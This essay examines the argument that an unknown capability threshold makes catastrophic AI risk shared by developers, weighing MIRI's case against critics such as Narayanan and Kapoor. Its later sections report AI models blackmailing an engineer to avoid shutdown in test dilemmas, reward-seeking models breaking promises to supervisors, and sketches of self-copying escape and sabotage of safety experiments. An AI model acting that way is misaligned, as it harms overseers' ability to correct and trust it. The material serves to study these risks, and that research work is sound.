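# The unknown capability threshold for catastrophic AI risk, and why developers share the danger

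## What is the argument, and what terms does it use?

Some AI researchers believe that at some level of capability an AI system with the wrong goals could cause a global catastrophe, that nobody knows where that level lies, and that the system's developers would suffer along with everyone else. If they are right, the competition to build stronger AI differs from an ordinary commercial or military race because the winner would share the losers' fate. The best-known statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. They wrote it for the general public and for political leaders, whom they urge to halt the work of frontier developers. These are the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind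 and Anthropic.

The worry begins with the fact that developers train modern AI models instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that training starts with billions of numbers, called weights, set to random values. The model receives an input and produces an output, and an automatic procedure adjusts each weight slightly to make the right answer more probable. After billions of repetitions the outputs become reliably good, but the developers cannot read the weights the way a programmer reads a program. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the process to growing a plant, which takes water and sunlight but no knowledge of DNA.

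Developers shape a system's goals in the same indirect way. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, including in situations it was not trained on. Those new situations cause most of the difficulty, because training can only reward behaviour that the trainers observe, and many different internal goals might produce the same good behaviour under observation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Early humans who liked sweet things found more energy-rich food and survived. Their descendants, who had far more control over their surroundings, invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy.

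Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system whose actions matter to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines it similarly, but adds that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that AI could cause enough disruption for humans to lose control even if no AI system gained it.

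### The five premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI capability will keep rising.
2. Some level of capability is enough for an AI system to overpower human control.
3. Alignment methods are not reliable at that level.
4. Nobody knows where that level is.
5. The resulting catastrophe would spare no one, developers included.

The conclusion is that each increase in AI capability puts the whole world at risk, no matter who makes it. The danger threshold is the unknown capability level above which an AI system that is not reliably aligned could cause a global catastrophe.

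MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) supports premise 1 with the history of the board game Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI also notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. This is decent evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point for machines, but weaker evidence about how fast general capability will rise, since Go has fixed rules and a program can practise it endlessly at almost no cost.

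Premise 2 does not require superintelligence. In the story Yudkowsky and Soares tell in their book, a system comparable to a "moderately genius human" is enough, because it can copy itself almost at once, think faster than people and work without rest. The danger threshold may therefore lie well below what anyone would call superintelligence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system would need both abilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, and a propensity to use them harmfully. Premise 3 concerns that propensity, and its plausibility depends on the evidence on alignment.

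Critics contest premise 4 the least. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they have "no idea where the thresholds are". They also say their case does not depend on a sudden jump, because slow improvement that eventually carries AI past human ability would be enough.

Premise 5 has drawn more resistance. In *Book Review*, the reviewer for the AI news site Transformer accepts that a superintelligence might have alien goals but finds no compelling account of why those goals must lead to human extermination, noting that humans still keep monkeys around. The book's answer is that most people wish orangutans well, yet humans still destroy their forests because they want the land. This example shows how indifference can kill, but not that it would kill everyone. However, the premise doesn't require extinction,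 because a permanent loss of control would take power away from the developers as surely as from anyone else. Shared exposure means that a catastrophe harms whoever caused it as much as everyone else.

The situation would be different if any of the premises were false. If alignment methods were reliable, crossing the threshold would be an achievement. If developers knew where the threshold was, they could advance to just below it and stop. If the catastrophe spared the developers who caused it, a developer might hope to profit at other people's expense, as in an arms race.

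These premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, though. We can be unsure where the threshold lies without having reason to think it is close, just as a bather may not know the depth at which a river becomes dangerous and still be quite sure that ankle-deep water is safe. Getting from premise 4 to "each step puts the world at risk" also requires that the next step carry a chance of catastrophe worth worrying about. That chance, given that no earlier step has caused the catastrophe, is the hazard rate, and much of the disagreement is about its size.

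### The ladder

Yudkowsky and Soares summarize the argument with an analogy, reproduced in Transformer, in which every competing AI company is climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below (10 billion dollars, then 50 billion, 250 billion, 1.25 trillion). But "if anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone", and nobody knows where the ladder ends.

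The word "anyone" matters because a company that stops climbing gives up the money and still dies if a rival keeps going. The rewards also grow steeply, with the fourth rung paying about four times as much as the first three together, so the temptation to continue is greatest after a run of successes. Yet the climbers learn very little from those successes, because surviving a rung proves only that it was not the top one.

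The two authors admit that they are not at all sure the next step up in AI capability would be fatal. They argue that "if we can't stop climbing while uncertainty remains, we predictably die". For example, if every step had a 5 percent chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving twenty steps would be about 36 percent, and it would keep falling toward zero with each further step.

The ladder image simplifies in ways that favour the conclusion. Its top rung is a sharp, fixed line, whereas the real danger threshold may be a range and may move upward as safety improves. The climbers can only climb or stop, but a real developer can also spend time and money on safety, and so can choose between racing (developing capability as fast as possible) and pacing (advancing it no faster than safety allows). Anyone who expects alignment research to succeed will think the ladder leaves out the most important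 variable.

### How the idea developed

The statistician I. J. Good at first held the opposite view. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote this passage often omit that condition. Barrat also found biographical notes from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Good now thought that international competition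 would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its modern form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview about the book, Bostrom (2014) said that most final goals would lead to humanity's destruction if an agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. His example is a system built to maximise the number of paperclips. It might eliminate people because they could switch it off, and because it could make more paperclips from their atoms. He saw no prospect of the world stopping AI development. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes his comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb, with "little idea when the detonation will occur".

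Bostrom's bomb analogy concerns an unknown date, which is slightly different from an unknown level. Someone could know exactly what a dangerous system would look like without knowing when it would be built. Here, threshold uncertainty means not knowing where the danger threshold lies, as distinct from not knowing how bad crossing it would be. Bostrom's book also contains this idea, in its description of a pivot point below which making an AI system smarter makes it safer and above which making it smarter makes it more dangerous.

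On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign it. The statement specifies no mechanism, probability or level of capability, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

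Yudkowsky and Soares's book followed in September 2025 and said outright what the statement had left open. According to *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, an introduction to the debate from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the book became a New York Times bestseller and drew many negative reviews.

### Nearly certain, or merely too risky

People who accept the argument hold it in two forms. In the strong form, catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. MIRI holds this position and calls human extinction "the expected outcome". Peter Barnett and Scher (2025), writing for MIRI's governance team in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that loss of control is the default result of superintelligence in the near term. MIRI's leaders tend to avoid giving a probability, but the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) guesses in his *Book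 Review* that theirs is around 95 to 99 percent. Their claim is conditional on present techniques and understanding, so they propose a long halt to development but do not rule out superintelligence forever.

The weak form of the argument holds that the catastrophe may well not happen, but the risk is too large to take. Alexander estimates the risk at below 25 percent and says most people in AI safety think in terms of 5, 15 or 30 percent. One person's estimates can also vary a lot. MIRI quotes Hinton as telling the Financial Times that 10 percent within twenty years would be a reasonable number, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50 percent.

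Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the weak form with a taxi at an opening drawbridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing the passenger and the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would decline, partly because five minutes is worth so little. But advanced AI might cure diseases, and Good once thought that human survival depended on it, so anyone making the weak form of the argument has to consider the benefits of the next step. Those benefits matter much less in the strong form, since few could justify near-certain extinction.

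One objection to both forms is that the argument depends on many assumptions, each of which could fail. If someone gives premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 a 60 percent chance each, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 13 percent. For that combined chance to reach 95 percent, each premise would need a probability of nearly 99 percent. The objection therefore seriously weakens the strong form but does little damage to the weak one. Alexander replies along similar lines that he finds it hard to choose probabilities that leave less than a 5 or 10 percent chance of the full disaster within a decade.

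Published criticism of the book mostly bears on the strong form as well. Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables and vague theory instead of evidence. Kraus (2025) reviews the book and states the verdict in the title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Unsettled questions give little support for near-certainty, but they are what people who hold the weak form worry about.

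Researchers outside MIRI share the concern. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a literature review, lists similar warnings from Bengio and colleagues and from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra argued in 2022 that the most straightforward way to build advanced AI would probably end in loss of control unless developers took specific countermeasures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly".

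People can support a ban without settling the capability threshold. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, over 50,000 people signed the call, including five Nobel laureates.

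### The danger threshold and trigger levels

In laws and company policies, "threshold" usually means a trigger level, which is a test score or an amount of computation at which some duty begins. People choose this level, and they may set it above or below the danger threshold without knowing which.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a trigger level themselves. They want an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They say nobody can calculate how many chips would be fatal, so they set the limit low on purpose to leave a margin of safety. But the limit applies to hardware, while the danger threshold is a level of capability. As researchers find more efficient methods, the same eight chips can produce a more capable system, so a fixed limit gradually loses its margin of safety. The book therefore also calls for a ban on publishing research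 that makes AI more efficient, a demand many readers find harder to accept.

If a system stays below the level that triggers a duty, the duty doesn't apply, but this is not evidence that the system is safe. The Future of Life Institute's proposal to prohibit superintelligence has the same problem. The law would have to define superintelligence, and if a system no smarter than a gifted human could already overpower human control, the prohibition would take effect too late.

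## What kind of threshold could there be?

AI capability may not have a single fatal rung with only safe ones below it, as the ladder in the dark does. People can mean at least four things by a danger threshold, and these differ in how much warning we would get and how much they leave for safety research to do.

### A line, a range, a moving level, or many systems at once

Nuclear physics has a clear example of a sharp threshold. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction grows explosively if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. An AI system that copied itself onto stolen computers would follow the same arithmetic. If defenders deleted copies so quickly that the average copy made only 0.9 replacements, the outbreak would fade away. At 1.1 replacements, there would be over a hundred copies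 for each original after fifty rounds. Even if the system's skill at copying itself improved smoothly, the outcome would change abruptly once the average passed 1.

The threshold could also be a range of capability over which the risk rises. For example, five successive steps in capability might carry a 0.1, 0.5, 2, 8 and 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The first three steps together would carry a risk of about 2.6 percent, and the last two about 26 percent. No single step is the threshold, and someone who lived through the first three would have seen nothing to worry about.

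*The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives an example of a steep range in a mathematical model of people who lose their own skills as they come to depend on AI. The model measures AI capability and human capability on scales that run up to 1. Human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80. Near an AI capability of 0.85, an increase of 0.01 lowers human capability by about 0.12. This steep range appears under every set of assumptions in the paper, but its position depends on them. The equations for the average person predict a tipping point only at an AI capability of 1, but in a simulation with random variation, people tip into dependence earlier. The model shows that a fairly sudden collapse doesn't need a sudden jump in AI capability, though it isn't evidence about real AI systems.

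The threshold might also depend on safety methods and society's defences. In the copying example, the tipping point is 1, but the skill an AI system needs to reach it depends on how fast defenders delete copies. With better defences, a system that was once dangerous becomes only a nuisance. In some formal models of AI competition, the safe level of capability likewise rises as developers invest in safety.

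In an interview quoted in Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a similar "loss-of-control transition", after which people no longer have a say in what happens. He adds that "these are not sharp transitions". An earlier transition, which is much harder to see, comes when the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. If dangerous systems were five years away and a solution eight years away, we would already be past that point, although nothing would have gone wrong yet. Russell says most of the people he talks to think we are past it. Unlike loss of control itself, this transition can be reversed, by slowing AI development or speeding up safety research enough that the solution comes first.

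A relative threshold can also fall. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a "state of vulnerability". Society enters it when AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction. Giving a model authority over a power grid makes it dangerous, even if it was harmless when it could only answer questions in a chat window. A government could therefore bring the danger closer by giving existing models more authority, even if no one trains a better one.

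Finally, many systems together might reach a level of danger that none of them reaches alone. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes how this could happen in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* A chief executive whose competitors take fast, good advice from AI has to take it too, and so does a general facing an AI-assisted enemy. Because the advice stays good, people eventually do little more than click "yes, go ahead". In the end they can't switch the systems off, just as they can't switch off the internet or capitalism. Testing each model on its own would not have revealed this danger, because no single system seized control.

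Shared flaws are another way for harm to add up. If a thousand companies use unrelated systems that each fail on one day in a hundred, the failures are scattered and other companies can cover for them. If all of them use the same model with the same flaw, they may fail on the same day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that such correlated errors don't require superintelligence, but warns that this doesn't show that moderately capable systems could end civilisation. Showing that requires a credible path to a permanent outcome, allowing for the safeguards that still work and the people who could rebuild. That seems to me the right standard for the whole idea that harm could add up to catastrophe. The delegation story comes closer to meeting it than the shared-flaws story, because it explains why nobody would reverse course.

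### Which capabilities would matter?

Any threshold has to be tied to particular capabilities, since an AI system may be far above human level at one task and hopeless at another. Much of the discussion centres on whether AI can automate AI research, because that ability could produce all the others.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, propose two thresholds that came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. An AI company reaches Threshold One when its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) do most of its internal research and engineering. It meets this test if it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The worry at this stage is that agents with the wrong goals could sabotage the company by falsifying the results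 of safety experiments or using its computers for research into escaping oversight.

Threshold Two is the point at which AI agents can rapidly improve themselves, or other AI systems, to catastrophic capabilities with little computation and little human help. Clymer and colleagues spell out each part:

- "Rapidly" means within about a year.
- "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
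- "Little computation" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training at the time.
- "Little human help" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

A system at Threshold Two might not yet be able to cause a catastrophe but could be about a year away from doing so, which makes Threshold Two a marker on the approach to the danger threshold. Clymer and colleagues say that AI systems may never reach it if fast and cheap improvement through software alone proves impossible. They offer no measurement for it, and they call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". When the paper appeared, many developers' safety policies already covered autonomous AI improvement. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

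Another candidate is the ability to survive without humans. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra defines a "self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots and power plants, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This standard is extremely demanding, because the systems would have to repair buildings, mine quartz, turn it into chips and find new sources of energy. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

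An escaped AI system that copies itself across the internet needs much less than full self-sufficiency, because people would still be running the power stations. Full self-sufficiency matters because an AI system that killed everyone before reaching it would lose the people it needs to keep running. But Cotra thinks the danger could begin earlier, since AI systems might take over and keep control while still depending on people for physical work. Waiting for clear proof of self-sufficiency before taking precautions could therefore be too late.

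The capability closest to the original argument is being able to defeat an organised human response. Stix and colleagues separate "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but can be contained with great difficulty, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. They differ in whether the human response succeeds. This capability is also the hardest to specify, because it depends on how united and well prepared the humans are and on how many AI systems take part. In her newsletter, Cotra considers forecasting when AI systems could take over if they worked together, but she prefers to forecast when they could be self-sufficient, partly because nobody agrees on what counts as a takeover.

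In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the long essay that contains the chapter on delegation, Aguirre argues that the danger lies in the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He doubts that any one ability is the dangerous one. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very good at its task but can do nothing else. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but waits for instructions. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that only humans combined all three properties at a high level. AI autonomy lagged behind at the time, and the large companies were spending heavily to improve it.

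If he is right, a system may be very strong on two of the properties and still be fairly safe, then become dangerous after a modest gain in the third. A customer could even cause that gain by no longer checking the system's work. Aguirre also says that his categories are points along continuous spectra, so the overlap has no definite edge. His account combines a range with a relative level, and it describes the danger more usefully than a single score would.

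### How smooth growth could mean a quick crossing

A gradual threshold can still be crossed quickly if capability grows fast enough. Suppose that AI research takes twelve months to double the capability of the best systems, on some suitable scale, and that the better systems then help with the research, so that each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The first five doublings take about 40 months. The next five take 13 months, and the five after that take a little over 4, even though capability never jumps.

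If instead each discovery makes the next one harder to find, and the extra help from AI doesn't make up for it, each doubling takes longer than the last. So the dispute is partly about whether research ability grows faster than research problems get harder.

AI could speed up its own development, which is a plausible reason to expect the faster case, at least for a while. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading lab will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways that AI progress could reinforce itself. AI agents might improve the algorithms they run on, or they might write training data, learn from it, and then write better training data. They call both ideas speculative. A bigger workforce also doesn't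 help much if the main constraint is computer chips or time to run experiments.

Rapid gains in AI capability are dangerous mainly because the responses to them are slow. Companies need time to test new safety measures, and legislatures need far longer to act. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that decisions will have to be made much faster than human institutions were built to make them. Clymer and colleagues noted in April 2025 that government testers assessed models only before public release and had no way to track the systems that companies used internally. The fastest gains might happen inside a company while the public is still using last year's model.

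### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a decisive capability threshold. Their view, "AI as normal technology", is that AI will be as important as electricity and will spread and cause harm in the ways that powerful technologies usually do. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they apply this view to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, and say that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts.

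Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, and power is its ability to change the world. People decide how much power a system gets. Even a highly capable system can't replace a medical researcher if nobody lets it run experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no level of capability at which humans must lose control. They expect businesses to have good commercial reasons to supervise AI, as self-driving car companies did, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

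They also think people have been misled about AGI by the example of nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion is impossible to miss and has immediate effects, but they expect neither to be true of AGI, because new technology takes decades to spread through an economy. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan says AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, and that this limits the speed of progress. Cotra asks whether better AI might avoid the wait by applying what it has learned in easier settings.

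Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement is a reason to expect a threshold. In a later restatement, AI as Normal Technology holds that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a system can't remove them by redesigning itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe safety doesn't depend on solving alignment, because people can control AI without it, and they don't think such control is particularly hard.

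This is a strong objection to one version of the argument. There probably isn't a score that makes a system catastrophic wherever it is and whatever it is allowed to do. But the objection doesn't rule out a threshold that is relative to society's defences, and it more or less describes one. People also decide how much power AI gets only while they can enforce the decision. A system that steals passwords or talks an employee into granting access has gained power that nobody chose to give it. How easily it can do so depends on its capability, so capability and power are not as separate as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires.

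Their opponents also argue that the companies that build AI can adopt it at once, even though hospitals and law firms may take decades to reorganise themselves around it. Planned Obsolescence argues that AI companies and chip makers will race to automate themselves, and that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will delay them by no more than a couple of years after the capabilities exist. A self-improvement loop requires only that the developer use its own AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by a group of forecasters that includes Scott Alexander, predicts such a loop within two to ten years, ending in systems so capable that present estimates of what AI can't do will no longer matter.

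That last claim is a forecast, not a refutation. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that self-improvement could produce "some discontinuities in impact", they want early warning systems for it, and they say in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it is achieved. They are also developing a way to detect when AI agents cross the capability thresholds they consider necessary, but not always sufficient, for large real-world effects. Both sides think that capability and deployment matter together, but they disagree about whether people will still be able to withhold power from systems much better than today's.

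### If there is only a slope

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no line, the argument loses its most frightening claim, that the next step might take the world from safety to ruin. Smaller disasters would also be more likely to come first. People might learn from several cases of bounded loss of control and tighten the rules. That would be an advantage over the ladder, where climbers who survive one rung learn almost nothing about the next.

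But a slope has no safe place to stop, even for a developer who knows its exact shape, whereas a developer who knew the position of a sharp line could stop just below it. Positions on a slope are only more or less risky, and the risk builds up for as long as anyone stays there. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe over fifty years is 39 percent. Stopping partway up would keep the rate from rising, but only better alignment and better defences could bring it down.

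## Why would crossing the threshold be dangerous while alignment is unsolved?

Most AI models behave well most of the time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) compares the values that Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would hold after full reflection with those of a median human. Hubinger finds the choice close and would probably pick Claude, but is still very worried about future models. Both opinions make sense if good behaviour below the danger threshold is weak evidence about behaviour above it.

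### Why good behaviour may not carry over

Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader (often another program) scores the attempt, and an automatic procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader scores only behaviour, so two goals that lead to the same behaviour get the same score.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that its trainers did not intend. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Nobody could have found the game-playing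 agent's problem from its training scores, because running right also reached the coin until someone moved it.

Greater capability can expose a difference in goals that was previously hidden. An AI system that cares about its developers' wishes and one that cares only about its scores may do identical work while people can supervise and retrain them. Similarly, an honest cashier and one who is merely afraid of the security camera both balance their tills while the camera works. If both AI systems became able to seize control of the scoring process, only the second would have a reason to do so.

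The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue. Developers can freely test a system on safe inputs, where an attempt to go rogue would fail. They can't do the same with dangerous inputs, because a system that fails a genuine test there has escaped. They therefore have to infer how it would behave on dangerous inputs from how it behaves on safe ones.

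That inference is unreliable even for today's models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents describing different sets of intended values, then gave both identical alignment training on examples of good behaviour. The models adopted different values in situations the examples did not cover, so the examples alone had not determined their values. The result is also mildly encouraging, since the researchers could influence the outcome and used the same method to reduce misbehaviour substantially.

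An AI system with a record of good behavior could still have a wrong goal, though none of this shows that a wrong goal is likely. How much that possibility matters depends on what happens after the first serious failure.

### The claim that there is only one attempt

Some technological failures kill or injure people but leave everyone else free to investigate and change course. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke apart in flight within three months. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure until it split, and traced the disasters to metal fatigue. Engineers designed later aircraft differently. Similarly, after doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects in 1961, manufacturers withdrew the drug and governments tightened drug-testing rules.

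Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers could not make superintelligence safe by trial and error. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they divide AI development into a time before the system could defeat humanity and a time after. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work in the second, when the system "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". The argument applies only to a failure that takes away people's ability to correct the system. If people eventually contained a loss of control over a powerful AI, they would learn a great deal from it.

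Barnett and colleagues, whose company Mechanize works on AI, see no reason to expect such a sharp divide. They point out that Microsoft can't easily be shut down but also can't take over the world, and they argue that AI systems will pass through the same middle ground. People will then have time to notice and fix problems, they say, just as OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and patching their faults. They also imagine parents genetically engineering smarter children over many generations. The enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else, but society would have had many chances to adjust. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that someone who enslaves young dragons gains little from their growing up slowly, because the adults will still burn their captors, to which Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows anything about how dragons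 mature.

The middle ground weakens the single-attempt claim, because a developer whose systems improve gradually will see more failures, and more informative ones, than the before-and-after picture implies. But aircraft engineers can also test past the dangerous point without hurting anyone. Before an airliner carries passengers, they load its wings in a hangar to one and a half times the greatest force they expect in service. An AI developer can't safely give a system a real opportunity to take over to see whether it does. The nearest substitute is a staged opportunity, which some models detect as a test.

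The value of gradual progress therefore depends on whether lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones. Four works from 2026 are relevant to this question.

### Which alignment training carries over?

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas and reported that they sometimes did terrible things, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the problem in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to a gap in their safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When a model had to act on its own using software tools, it seemed to treat the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and act like a fictional AI character.

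The researchers then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy blackmailed someone, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime when tempted to. They counted the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
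| The same, with the AI giving ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Surprisingly, training on the examples in the last row matched the best test result with a twenty-eighth of the text, even though those examples looked least like the test, since the AI was only giving advice and had no temptation to resist. It also gave the best result on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the test lowered the test score without a comparable improvement on the audit. Anthropic had the same problem with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on such near-copies, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

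In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. So alignment training can carry over to very different situations, at least in today's models, but a developer can also get an excellent test score from training that barely carries over.

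Kutasov and colleagues call the alignment of superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem" and say that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action. They ran their experiments mainly on small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence of how their methods scale. They also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

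### Learning to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues studied one wrong goal, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader rewards and does that, even when its developers want something else. Such a model normally looks the same as one that tries to do what its developers want, because the grader mostly rewards what they want. The researchers told the two apart by changing what the model had learned about its grader.

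Researchers used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. They trained a second copy on the same material with the preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

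A version from late in training broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On a set of 14 coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader more on trivial matters of style, while their responses to other authorities changed comparatively little.

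The accompanying blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes asking a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4.

This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training can produce the split between goal and behaviour that the argument needs. But these versions of o3 had no safety training, so we can't infer from their behaviour how the released model would act. vigji (2026) also tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3 and didn't find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, posted on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk). Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase in future models because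 developers are doing much more reinforcement learning, but their forecast is based on one family of models, and the Olmo result is a reason to treat it as tentative.

There is, however, a theory of why it might happen. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 practice attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. With 10 kinds, a trick that works on only one has 10,000 attempts in which to earn rewards and become established. With 1,000 kinds, it has only 100. The habit of working out what the grader wants can earn rewards in all 100,000 attempts either way, so variety favors it over the narrow tricks.

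Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, expresses this kind of reasoning mathematically. It breaks down the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking. A simpler model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can prevail even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the variety required by a fixed factor.

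This theory is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that more varied safety training made alignment carry over better. Varied training favours whatever earns rewards across many tasks, which includes sincerely doing what the developers want when the graders are accurate. Where the graders make mistakes, the reward-seeker does better. The theory therefore doesn't imply that stronger models must become reward-seekers, but it does imply that developers can't train the problem away just by adding more kinds of task, and that the quality of the grading matters a great deal. Grading is likely to get harder as models take on work that people can't easily check.

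### A mixed verdict from the developers

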